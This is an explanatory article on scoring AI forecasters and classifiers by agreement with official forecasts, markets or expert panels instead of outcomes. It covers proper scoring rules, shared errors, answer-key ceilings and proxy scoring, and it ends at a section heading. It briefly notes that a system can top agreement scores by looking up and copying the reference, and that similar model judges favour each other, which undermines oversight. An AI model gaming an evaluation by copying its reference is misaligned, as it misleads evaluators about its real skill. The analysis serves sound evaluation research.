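# Scoring AI systems by agreement with an official forecast or expert consensus

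## What does it mean to score an AI system by agreement with a human forecast or judgment?

AI systems now make many predictions and judgments that people used to make, such as estimating the chance that a central bank will cut interest rates or deciding whether a scan shows a tumour. An evaluator can score such a system by comparing its answers with what actually happened or with what an authoritative human source said about the same case. Evaluators often choose the human source because it is available straight away, but the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about which system is better.

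The *outcome* is what happened, or what is true, as established independently of the human source. The *reference* is the human forecast, estimate or verdict that the evaluator compares with the system's answer. An *outcome score* rises as the system's answer gets closer to the outcome, and an *agreement score* rises as the answer gets closer to the reference.

When scoring a forecast, it matters more that the reference is independent than that it is perfect. Meteorologists check a forecast against an observation of the weather or a good estimate of it, according to a guide from the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research. They mostly ignore the errors in their rain gauges, which is tolerable as long as those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. The gauge errors also don't tend to be in the same direction as the official forecast's errors.

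References come in several kinds:

- An official forecast comes from a body with formal responsibility for the subject, such as a weather service or a central bank.
- A market or crowd estimate is either a price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, or a median of many people's forecasts.
- An expert panel's verdict is the answer that a group of specialists reaches by vote or discussion.

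A *consensus* is a reference that combines many judgments, as markets, crowds and panels do. An official forecast is a consensus only if the institution produces it this way.

### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

Brier (1950) introduced the standard outcome score for probabilities in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He was responding to weather forecasters who ended up "playing the system" because they often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He wanted a scheme that would not push forecasters in any undesirable direction.

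The result, in its modern form for yes/no questions, is the *Brier score*: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. (Brier's original formula also added the squared error on the "no" side, so its values are exactly double.)

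This is an example of a *proper scoring rule*, a rule under which a forecaster expects the best score by stating their true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the condition as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q), where S(P, Q) is the penalty that a forecaster who believes Q expects from reporting P. The rule is *strictly* proper if only the honest report achieves the minimum. For the Brier score the check takes one line. A forecaster who believes the probability is q, and reports p, expects to pay

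q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so the forecaster's report can't change it. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when p equals q.

Many natural-looking scores fail this test. Simple accuracy counts a forecast as correct if it falls on the right side of 50%, so forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score, and the forecaster has no reason to report one rather than the other. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure on yes/no questions.

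Suppose an official forecast gives an event a 40% chance, but the evidence supports 70%. One system answers 70% and another copies the official 40%. If the evaluator uses squared distance from the official forecast, the first system's penalty is (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09 and the second's is 0. If the evaluator uses the Brier score, and 70% is the right probability, the first system's expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The second's is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.30, so the ranking reverses.

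It's worth also working out the case where the official forecast was right all along:

| Answer | Squared distance from the official forecast | Expected Brier score if the true chance is 70% | Expected Brier score if the true chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 40% (copy) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Which forecast has the best expected Brier score depends on the facts, but squared distance from the human forecast ignores them. A system that departs from that forecast by 0.3 is penalized 0.09 whether it has spotted something important or made a blunder.

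The reversal does not depend on using squared error, because every strictly proper rule gives the true probability a better expected score than any other answer. When 70% is correct, it therefore scores better than 40% under any such rule. Proper rules can still rank imperfect forecasts differently. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the true chance is 70% and the forecasts are 79% and 60%. The 79% forecast has the better expected Brier score, while the 60% forecast does slightly better under the logarithmic score, another proper rule.

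All of this holds only in expectation. On a single event with a 70% chance, the copier gets the better Brier score the 30% of the time that the event doesn't happen. An evaluator who relies on outcomes therefore needs many questions to average out luck.

### Three practices that people confuse

Papers and leaderboards that set an AI system beside a human forecast may be doing quite different things.

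**Scoring distance from a forecast.** This method uses a human forecast in place of the outcome in the scoring formula. In the general version, given by Witkowski and colleagues, a system receives 1 − (y − r)², where y is its probability and r is the reference forecast. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of AI forecasting, originally scored market questions this way until the event was settled, then replaced the provisional score with one based on the outcome. The *score for copying*, which a system would get by submitting the reference forecast unchanged, is always the maximum. Paleka and colleagues point out that when the reference is the crowd's forecast, a system can match it by looking it up, without forecasting anything.

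**Scoring both on the outcome.** The AI system and the human forecast can both be scored against what happened, to see which did better. Weather researchers have long compared forecasts this way, defining a forecast's "skill" as its accuracy relative to a "reference forecast", usually a crude one such as the long-run average for the season. "Reference" has a different meaning there, because a forecaster gets credit for beating it.

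Suppose a market gives an interest-rate cut a 70% chance and a language model gives it 55%. Once outcomes are known, we can test whether the model should replace the market and, separately, whether combining the two would reduce error. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) make this distinction in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* They tested four older open-weight models on 4,974 questions with known outcomes, against forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods. The best model alone had a Brier score about 25% worse than the existing forecasts (after a routine recalibration of the latter). Yet mixing the models' answers into those forecasts improved them by 3.35%, so the answers contained useful information despite being less accurate overall.

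An agreement score could not have detected this. In the algebra that Tiwari and colleagues use, a model's value depends on whether its disagreements with the existing forecast tend to point away from that forecast's errors. Squared distance from a forecast measures only the average size of the disagreements, so it can't show whether they do.

**Using a human verdict as the answer key.** If three radiologists read each of a thousand chest scans and a benchmark stores their majority vote as the correct diagnosis, a system that matches the vote on 920 scans gets a reported "accuracy" of 92%. This is still agreement scoring, with right-or-wrong marks in place of distances. It's harder to notice because the vote is stored where readers expect the truth, and often nobody plans to replace it with anything better. When the panel misses a tumour, a system that also misses it is marked correct for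 a *shared error*, a mistake that both make on the same case, and a system that finds the tumour is marked wrong.

### Why evaluators use agreement at all

Despite these problems, people score AI systems against human forecasts because the wait for the outcome is often too long. Witkowski and colleagues give the examples of whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030, and of an intelligence agency that wants to hire good forecasters but can't hold the vacancies open until enough outcomes are known. AI developers are in a similar position, as they want to compare new models within days.

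Testing on past events avoids the delay, but the model may have learned the answer in training, or may be able to infer it from the fact that someone is asking. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if an evaluator already has the answer in 2025, it must be "no", and the model can work that out without any forecasting ability.

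In other cases the outcome exists but is impractical to establish. A hospital might have to follow thousands of people for years, or perform medically unjustified biopsies, to learn whether each apparently healthy scan in a large collection came from a healthy patient. A panel of radiologists can label the same scans in weeks.

Some outcomes can never be observed. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues wanted forecasts of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Nobody would ever know how many people would have died under the policies the country didn't adopt, so the researchers divided skilled forecasters into separate teams and paid each person according to how close they came to the other team's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) lists conditional and causal forecasts like these among the abilities that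 researchers have yet to demonstrate in AI, even though AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

The remaining reason is that the authoritative source is usually more accurate than a weak system. If a model is much less accurate than the forecasters behind the reference, most of its departures from their forecasts will be mistakes, and moving closer to those forecasts will generally make it more accurate. Language models fit this description in 2024, when they did significantly worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

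The assumption that the human reference is better than the AI system is less safe now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, although the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Market prices have been harder to beat. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries on ForecastBench did significantly worse than the market price. Whether the reference is better than the system therefore depends on which reference and which system are compared, and an evaluator can't determine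 this from the agreement score.

### Herding and dissent

People who know they will be judged against a consensus may shade their answers towards it. *Herding* means reporting an answer closer to the consensus than one's own evidence supports, and *anti-herding* means reporting one further away. If the consensus is 40% and a forecaster's evidence supports 70%, then a report of 50% is herding and a report of 85% is anti-herding. Both lack what the meteorologist Allan Murphy called consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's best judgment. Murphy distinguished this from quality, the match between the forecast and what happened.

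Herding is hard to detect from outside because it depends on how an answer relates to the evidence behind it. A system that answers 40% when the consensus is 40% may have suppressed a better estimate, or may have reached 40% independently. It may also have reasonably treated the consensus as evidence, in which case its best estimate has changed and it isn't herding.

*Dissent* is simpler to observe. It is any answer that departs from the reference, whether right or wrong.

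The reciprocal-scoring paper gives an example of how a score can discourage useful dissent. A forecaster has read a relevant article in a language that few others know, and expects the other team to have missed it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this forecaster does better by ignoring the article, since the payment depends on what the other team will say. They propose large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%. That seems a reasonable fix for information that is merely hard to find, but it helps much less with an insight that hardly anyone on the other team would reach. A system that is better than its human reference would presumably have more such insights.

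An agreement score therefore raises two questions. The first is what it can measure, since a perfect copy of the reference gets top marks and a system more accurate than the reference cannot score higher. The second is what behaviour it rewards once developers use it to choose or train systems. In the example above, a developer who chose the system closer to the official forecast would keep the one that gave 40%.

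## How does the reference limit the skill that can be measured?

An agreement score depends on how often the system is right, how often the reference is right, and how often both are wrong on the same case. A mediocre system can therefore outscore a perfect one if it shares enough of the reference's mistakes.

### Yes/no judgments

Suppose the reference is right with probability q and the system with probability p. Suppose also that their errors are *independent*, so the system is no more likely to get a case wrong when the reference does. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the two agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

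expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses this formula to calculate how often two observers would agree by chance. If the reference is right 85% of the time, a system with the same accuracy has an expected score of 0.745, and one that is right 95% of the time has an expected score of 0.815. A system that copies the reference gets 1, but a perfect system gets only 0.85 because the evaluator marks it wrong whenever the reference is wrong.

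Leaving the copier aside, these scores are in the right order. The formula is the same as (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p, so each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 2q − 1 points of agreement, or 0.7 points in this example. That is positive whenever q is above one half. As long as the reference beats a coin toss, independent errors shrink the differences between systems but keep them in order. (With k possible answers, and wrong answers spread evenly among them, the reference only has to be right more often than 1/k.)

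Independence is a strong assumption, though, and a lot changes without it. Let s be the share of cases on which the system and the reference are both wrong. The system alone is then wrong on 1 − p − s of the cases, and the reference alone on 1 − q − s. Those are all the disagreements, so

agreement = p + q − 1 + 2s.

Suppose a reference is wrong on 150 of 1,000 cases. A system that repeats all 150 mistakes and makes 50 more disagrees with the reference only on those 50, so it scores 0.95 despite being right just 80% of the time. A perfect system disagrees with the reference on 150 cases and scores 0.85.

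The table shows how systems score against this reference when their errors are independent of the reference's errors, and when they share as many of those errors as their accuracy allows.

| System's accuracy | Score with independent errors | Score with as many shared errors as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 85% | 0.745 | 1.00 (copy) |
| 95% | 0.815 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

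In the right-hand column, the score is highest for the system that copies the reference, then falls as the systems get better. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this in general for yes/no labels. If every system is right wherever the reference is right, the systems can differ only on cases that the reference gets wrong. Each of those cases that a system gets right lowers its agreement score, so ranking by agreement exactly reverses the true ranking.

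The researchers had AI-written labels in mind, and illustrated the problem on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They used GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, as the answer key. They then scored Claude Sonnet and a set of fictitious improved versions, made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. Every version was therefore better than Claude, but scoring against GPT-4 badly distorted the ranking.

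### When a worse system wins

Take a more accurate system A and a less accurate system B. B gets the higher agreement score if

2(s_B − s_A) > p_A − p_B,

that is, if its additional shared errors exceed half the gap in accuracy. When A is perfect this becomes very simple: B wins if more than half of B's errors are ones that the reference also makes. The 80% system above shares three quarters of its errors with the reference, so it wins comfortably.

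A system can therefore agree with the reference too often. If a panel is known to be right 85% of the time and a system matches it on 92% of cases, then, sampling luck aside, the system must be making mistakes, most of which the panel also made. A score of exactly 0.85 is very weak evidence about accuracy, because a perfect system gets it, and so does a system that is right only 70% of the time but repeats all of the panel's errors.

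An evaluator who doesn't know the overlap can trust the ranking only when the systems are very far apart in accuracy. Dorner and colleagues show that if the marks a system gets from the key match its true marks at a rate r, then a gap in accuracy of more than 2(1 − r) guarantees the right order. For r = 0.85, that's 30 percentage points, while leading AI models often differ by one or two. Checking some cases against the truth can correct the bias. But Dorner and colleagues also prove that when the key is no more accurate than the system, no correction method can reduce the number of true answers needed by more than half.

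A system can share the reference's errors without copying them, because hard cases tend to mislead everyone. Suppose 40 of 1,000 insurance claims are fraudulent. Human reviewers catch 15 of the frauds, miss 25, and approve every honest claim, so they are right 97.5% of the time. If systems are scored by agreement with the reviewers, a perfect detector disagrees on the 25 missed frauds and scores 0.975. A program that approves every claim, without seeing the reviewers' decisions, disagrees on the 15 frauds they caught and scores 0.985. It beats the perfect detector because the reviewers miss more than half of the frauds, which their high overall accuracy hides.

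Statisticians who study imperfect reference standards describe the same pattern. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reports that scoring against an imperfect reference commonly understates a classifier's accuracy if its errors are independent of the reference's, and overstates it if the two sets of errors are strongly correlated. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons between two tests and found that the estimated difference was badly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. This fits the inequality above, in which equal overlaps cancel out.

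### How often do AI systems share errors with the reference?

Where the truth is available for at least some cases, the overlap can be measured. Geirhos and colleagues define *error consistency* as the agreement beyond what independence predicts, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The 80% system in the example agrees with the reference on 95% of cases, compared with the 71% expected if their errors were independent. Its κ is therefore (0.95 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or about 0.83, on a scale where independent errors give 0.

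They applied this to people and image-recognition networks sorting altered pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes, into 16 categories. In two of the three experiments with altered pictures, consistency between networks and people was close to zero. The networks were much more consistent with each other, and in all three experiments, they were more consistent with each other than people were. Human answers would therefore have been a nearly independent reference for those networks, but another network's answers would have been a very poor one.

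Language models may be different, since they learn from text that people wrote and could pick up people's mistakes along with their knowledge. The evidence here compares models with each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine language models marked other models' answers from their own knowledge, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, marked with a real key, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Every judge favoured models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

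### Numerical forecasts

For forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, write each forecast as the outcome plus an error. When the evaluator subtracts the reference from the system's forecast, the outcome cancels and only the errors remain. If neither forecast is biased, the expected squared distance between them is

Var(system's error) + Var(reference's error) − 2 × Cov(system's error, reference's error).

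The covariance term does the same job as the shared errors in the yes/no case. Suppose the official forecast has an error with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A perfect forecaster has no error, so its expected squared distance from the official forecast is 2² = 4. Now take a system with a standard deviation of 2.2 degrees, slightly worse than the official forecast, whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the official ones. Its expected squared distance is

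4.84 + 4 − 2 × 0.9 × 2.2 × 2 = 0.92.

Lower is better, so the system looks more than four times as good as the perfect forecaster.

A system scores better than a perfect forecaster if the standard deviation of its errors is less than 2ρ times that of the reference's errors, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of errors. If ρ is 0.9 and the reference's errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the limit is 3.6 degrees, so a system nearly twice as inaccurate as the official forecast can still outscore a perfect forecaster.

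If the errors are independent, their covariance is zero, and every system's score increases by the reference's own variance. The systems' order and the gaps between their scores therefore stay the same, whereas in the yes/no case the gaps shrink.

Bias in the reference has the same effect as a shared error, and averaging over more forecasts doesn't remove it. It adds a term to the formula, the squared difference between the system's bias and the reference's. If the official forecast is 1 degree too warm on average, this term adds a penalty of 1² = 1 for an unbiased system and none for a system that is also 1 degree too warm.

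### Correlations with human ratings

When people rate something on a scale, such as the quality of an essay, evaluators often report the correlation between the system's ratings and theirs. The corresponding limit comes from test theory, which treats each human rating as a *true score* plus random error. The *reliability* of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from true scores. If the random error has nothing to do with the system's answers, it adds spread to the human ratings without adding any covariance with the system, and so

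correlation with the ratings = correlation with the true scores × √reliability.

Psychologists call this shrinkage *attenuation*, and the correction for it goes back to Spearman's *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (1904). If the reference's reliability is 0.64, the expected correlation is only 0.80 even for a system that reproduces the true scores exactly. Brain researchers use the same result to calculate how well a perfect model could predict noisy scans, a limit they call the noise ceiling. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* derives this limit from the same assumption of independent error.

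"Ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a system can exceed √reliability by also matching the reference's random errors. A system that copies the reference exactly gets a correlation of 1. A correlation above √reliability is therefore a warning that the system may be reproducing those errors, much like agreement above the panel's own accuracy.

The "true score" is the average rating that a very large number of similar raters would give, which may not be the correct rating. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), the average of 80 raters' fluency marks had a reliability of 0.979. This puts the ceiling at about 0.99, so random error hardly matters. But the reliability would be just as high if all 80 raters marked down the same accent, and a fairer system would score lower for not doing so.

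Some researchers in educational testing try to estimate a system's error against the true score directly. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses the proportional reduction in mean squared error, which is 1 minus the ratio of the system's mean squared error to the variance of the true scores. Evaluators can calculate it only if more than one person has marked at least some of the work, because they can't separate a marker's error from the true score with a single mark. The measure removes the penalty for disagreeing with one marker's mistake, but not for disagreeing with a mistake that all the markers make.

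### Soboroff's argument about the answer key

Soboroff (2024) writes in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that "no system can outperform the evaluation's answer key." He works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running annual evaluation of search systems. TREC assessors create the answer key by reading documents that the competing systems have found and marking which are relevant to each query.

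His argument starts from how the scores work. A search system gets the maximum score if it lists every document marked relevant ahead of every other document. Anyone can turn the assessor's answer key into such a list, so the key gets a perfect score. If a system is better than the assessor and finds a relevant document that the assessor wrongly rejected, it loses marks. It also loses marks if the assessor never saw the document, because TREC scoring treats unread documents as irrelevant.

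Soboroff illustrates the point by swapping the roles. An evaluator could treat the system's output as the truth and use the same calculation to measure the "effectiveness" of the human assessor.

He had seen an extreme version in 2001, when he and two colleagues replaced TREC's key with documents picked at random from those the systems had found. The best systems then scored like the worst. Two other researchers, Aslam and Savell, later explained that the random key favoured documents that many systems retrieved. The best systems stood out partly by finding documents that the others missed.

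Soboroff's practical concern is answer keys written by language models. A better model can improve on the old model's key only by departing from it, so it will look worse. He also applies the argument to human keys, and concludes that "super-human" results on benchmarks are just measurement error. He allows an exception when the people being tested didn't write the key, as in a standardized exam, where a language model can beat most people.

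The theorem is correct, but it limits the score more than it limits what an evaluator can learn. In the earlier example with independent errors, the 95% system scored 0.815 and the 85% system 0.745, so the scores ranked the two systems correctly even though the better one was more accurate than the key. An evaluator who knew the key's accuracy, q, and knew that the errors were independent could recover the better system's accuracy as (0.815 + 0.85 − 1) / (2 × 0.85 − 1) = 0.95. Soboroff's pessimism is justified when nobody knows how the errors overlap, and usually nobody does.

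### Is agreement between annotators a ceiling?

Many researchers in language processing assume a different ceiling. Before testing a system, they often have two people (*annotators*) label the same examples and measure how often the two agree. They then treat this rate as the most that any system could achieve, reasoning that if people agree with each other only 75% of the time, a machine can't be expected to agree with them more than that.

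Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the idea that a system's score can't exceed the agreement between human annotators. They found six papers that stated it outright, some by leading researchers, but none cited a source, and a professional literature search service couldn't find one either. The service did find six papers reporting a total of 20 systems that had scored higher than the agreement between annotators, on tasks such as identifying medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in courtroom testimony. Among these systems, the median agreement between annotators was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836. Because the search was for counterexamples, the results show that systems can exceed the supposed limit, but not how often they do.

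Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to show why. In their basic version, each example is a single number x, drawn from a bell curve. Two simulated annotators label examples "yes" or "no" at random, and the probability of "yes" rises smoothly with x. Each annotator labels half of the 1,000 training examples, and a simple statistical model learns from the combined labels. Both annotators and the model then label the same 100 new examples.

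Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 score against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. (F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases found.) On Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, the figures were 0.35 and 0.16. The annotators' randomness averages out over the training examples, so the model learns their common tendency and always gives the more likely answer. It therefore agrees with an annotator more closely than a second annotator does, because the second annotator's labels add their own noise.

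Richie and colleagues then made things harder for the model. They gave the annotators different thresholds for saying "yes", varied their consistency, hid from the model some of the information the annotators used, and in some runs made the model's own answers random too. The model still came out ahead in 46 of 54 combinations, and in all eight exceptions it lacked information that the annotators were using. Surprisingly, the model's lead grew when the annotators had different thresholds, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other.

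The reference also limits the skill that can be measured on yes/no judgments. Two annotators who are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, agree with each other on 74.5% of cases. A system that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, agrees with either annotator on 81.5% of cases, and a perfect system agrees on 85%. Correlations are limited in the same way. If two equally reliable raters correlate at 0.64 with each other, a perfect system correlates at 0.80 with each of them.

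So the two claims about ceilings are about different scores. Soboroff's limit is the answer key's score against itself, which is always 1. Agreement between annotators is a second fallible person's score against the key, which Soboroff notes would necessarily be less than perfect. A system can score higher than that person, but not higher than 1.

A system that scores higher than the second person may not be better than a person. If the system's errors are independent of the key's, a score of 0.815 means that it is right 95% of the time. But a system that is right only 85% of the time, no better than the annotators, gets the same score if it shares about 58 errors per 1,000 cases with the key, instead of the 22 or so expected by chance. A system trained on labels from the same annotators could easily do that if they have habitual mistakes that it can learn. In that case, Soboroff's diagnosis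 of measurement error would be right.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) still calls human agreement "the practical ceiling for an automated scorer" on subjective criteria. It compares the average correlation between pairs of human raters with the correlation between an AI judge and the raters' consensus. These are not equivalent, because a consensus is less noisy than a single rater, so almost any competent rater will correlate better with the consensus than with another rater. In the speaking-test data, pairs of raters had an average correlation of 0.39, but a single rater's correlation with the 80-rater consensus was about 0.62.

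This mismatch can also make the AI look better than it is. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an AI judge matched the average of 16 experts better than the experts matched each other in pairs. That result on its own doesn't show that the judge was better than a typical expert. A fairer test compares each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) did this for a judge based on GPT-5, which came closer to the group average than 29 of 36 people did. The judge's ratings tracked the group about as well as the average of two randomly chosen people's ratings.

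A score near the human level is hard to interpret, as search evaluation shows. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had new assessors re-mark documents for 43 queries from TREC's 2019 collection. The new marks often differed from the old ones, yet the ranking of search systems barely changed (a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order). The main exceptions were systems built on or trained from large language models, some of which dropped noticeably.

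The researchers also scored the new assessors as if they were search systems, using the original key. On a scale from 0 to 1, the assessors' combined judgments scored 0.81, while the leading systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. Parry and colleagues suggest that a score above 0.81 might mean that a system has overfitted to the original assessors' opinions. That's plausible for a collection that researchers have reused for years, but a system that judged relevance more consistently than the new assessors could also score above 0.81, for the reasons Richie and colleagues give.

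## When does scoring against a consensus still measure accuracy?

An agreement score can measure accuracy well if the consensus is right on average and the forecaster can't see it or guess its mistakes. With only a few questions, it can measure accuracy slightly better than an outcome score. The evidence comes mainly from two methods for scoring human forecasters, proxy scoring and reciprocal scoring.

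### Proxy scoring

Witkowski and colleagues use the term *proxy* for a reference that stands in for the outcome. A forecaster who reports a probability y gets a penalty of (y − r)², where r is the reference.

Suppose the true chance of an event is t, and the forecaster knows this. The reference is a crowd's average forecast, which would have come out a little differently with other people in the crowd. The forecaster knows roughly how it varies, but has no idea what value it has taken this time. The expected penalty is

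(y − average value of r)² + Var(r).

The forecaster's report can't change Var(r), the variance of the reference, so the report with the best expected score is the reference's average value. Any other report does worse in expectation, so honestly reporting t is best only if that average equals t. This proves the paper's theorem that the quadratic rule is strictly proper if and only if the reference equals the true probability on average. Witkowski and colleagues call such a reference *unbiased*.

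Scoring against an unbiased reference can still favor accurate forecasts, even when the reference is quite inaccurate. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, the reference is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, and the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the reference. A forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.04 either way. A forecast of 50% gets a penalty of either 0 or 0.16, which averages 0.08. Forecasting the true chance gives the lowest average penalty, although the reference is always off by 20 points.

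Ordinary outcome scoring is a special case of scoring against an unbiased but noisy reference. The outcome of a 70% event is 1 seven times in ten and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.7 even though it is always at least 30 points from 0.7. Its variance is 0.21, compared with 0.04 for the crowd in the example.

### What happens if the reference is biased or visible

Suppose the reference r is higher than the true chance t by b on average. The expected penalty for reporting y is then (y − t − b)² + Var(r), which is lowest when y = t + b. A forecaster who believes the true chance is 70%, and has noticed that the crowd runs 10 points too low (b = −10), therefore minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 60%.

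Witkowski and colleagues think forecasters are perhaps unlikely to know the bias. That assumption seems reasonable for volunteers answering a few dozen questions about world politics. It's less safe for an AI system trained to match thousands of past references, because the training will push its answers towards t + b even if nobody has noticed the bias.

The reference also has to be unbiased at every level of probability. A cautious crowd might say 80% when the true chance is 90%, and 20% when it is 10%. Its errors cancel out over all the questions, but an AI system scored against it still gets the best score by reporting 80% and 20%.

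Scoring against a reference forecast can penalize a more accurate system even when the reference is *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% on half of all days and 10% on the other half. An official forecast that always says 30% is perfectly calibrated. A system that correctly forecasts 50% or 10% each day has an expected Brier score of 0.17, where lower is better, against 0.21 for the official forecast. But its squared distance from the official forecast is 0.04 every day, while a system that always answers 30% gets a perfect score of zero.

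It matters why a reference is inaccurate. If its errors are random, a system can be far more accurate than the reference and still get the best expected score of any system without access to it. But if the reference is inaccurate because it leaves out information, a system that has that information loses marks for using it.

The theorem also assumes that the forecaster doesn't know the value of r. A forecaster who knows r gets no penalty for copying it and a positive penalty for reporting anything else, whatever the true chance is. In the earlier example, a forecaster who sees that the reference is 50% minimizes the penalty by reporting 50%, despite knowing that the true chance is 70%. Partial knowledge of r has a similar effect, because the best report is always the forecaster's expectation of r given everything they know. If the reference is today's market price, someone who has seen yesterday's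 price should usually report a number close to yesterday's.

### A test on real forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scoring on data from the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts of geopolitical events for the US intelligence community. One question was whether Angela Merkel would win the next election for German chancellor. The researchers took questions from 2013–14 and averaged each person's forecasts from the first week after a question opened. The resulting dataset had 426 forecasters and 98 questions.

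Their reference was the *extremized mean*, which takes the crowd's average forecast, m, and pushes it away from 50%:

r = m² / (m² + (1 − m)²).

The researchers extremized the average forecast, turning 70% into about 84%, because each forecaster may have only part of the evidence. For example, a coin might land heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. Someone who has seen it land heads once should give the next toss a 68% chance of heads. If two people have each seen a different toss land heads, they will both say 68%, but their combined evidence justifies about 76%. If they both saw the same toss, 68% is already right. The correct amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share. The researchers used a setting that had worked well in earlier seasons.

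They then took 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they drew 30 questions at random and used the outcomes to decide which forecaster was better. They checked how often a score on a second set of questions picked the same forecaster.

Thirty outcomes aren't enough to identify the better forecaster reliably, so the researchers corrected for this. Scores based on two sets of 30 outcomes favored the same forecaster 71% of the time. If their errors are independent, each set identifies the better forecaster about 82% of the time. Proxy scores on 30 questions agreed with outcome scores on which forecaster was better 65% of the time. Under the same assumption, proxy scores identified the better forecaster an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for outcome scores.

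Proxy scores picked the better forecaster 73% of the time, and outcome scores did so 82% of the time. Tossing a coin would pick the better forecaster half the time, so proxy scores improved on chance by 23 percentage points and outcome scores by 32. By that measure, proxy scores achieved about 72% of what outcome scores did. Witkowski and colleagues give a figure of around 89%, which compares the two rates without subtracting chance.

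With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome scores, probably because they depend less on luck. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives an event a 70% chance and another gives it 50%. The outcome score favours the better forecaster only if the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The proxy score favours them whenever the reference forecast is above 60%, so a crowd forecast that is usually within 10 points of the true probability will usually favour the better forecaster.

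Using more questions averages out luck but doesn't remove bias in the consensus. If the crowd tends to say 55% for events like this, the proxy score will favour the worse forecaster no matter how many questions the evaluator uses. In the test, proxy scores improved more slowly than outcome scores from the fifth question onwards and seemed to be levelling off below them. The researchers take this as a sign that the extremized mean was slightly biased.

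According to Telling the Future's *the forecasting proficiency test*, reliably separating skill from luck with outcome scores takes around 100 questions. The Good Judgment Project needed nine months to gather that many questions.

Proxy scores did better when the goal was to predict who would do best on currently open questions. The researchers calculated proxy scores on the 30 questions whose outcomes would later decide the winner. These scores correctly predicted the winner 71% of the time, as often as outcome scores from 30 other questions did.

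### How well do proxy scores identify the best forecasters?

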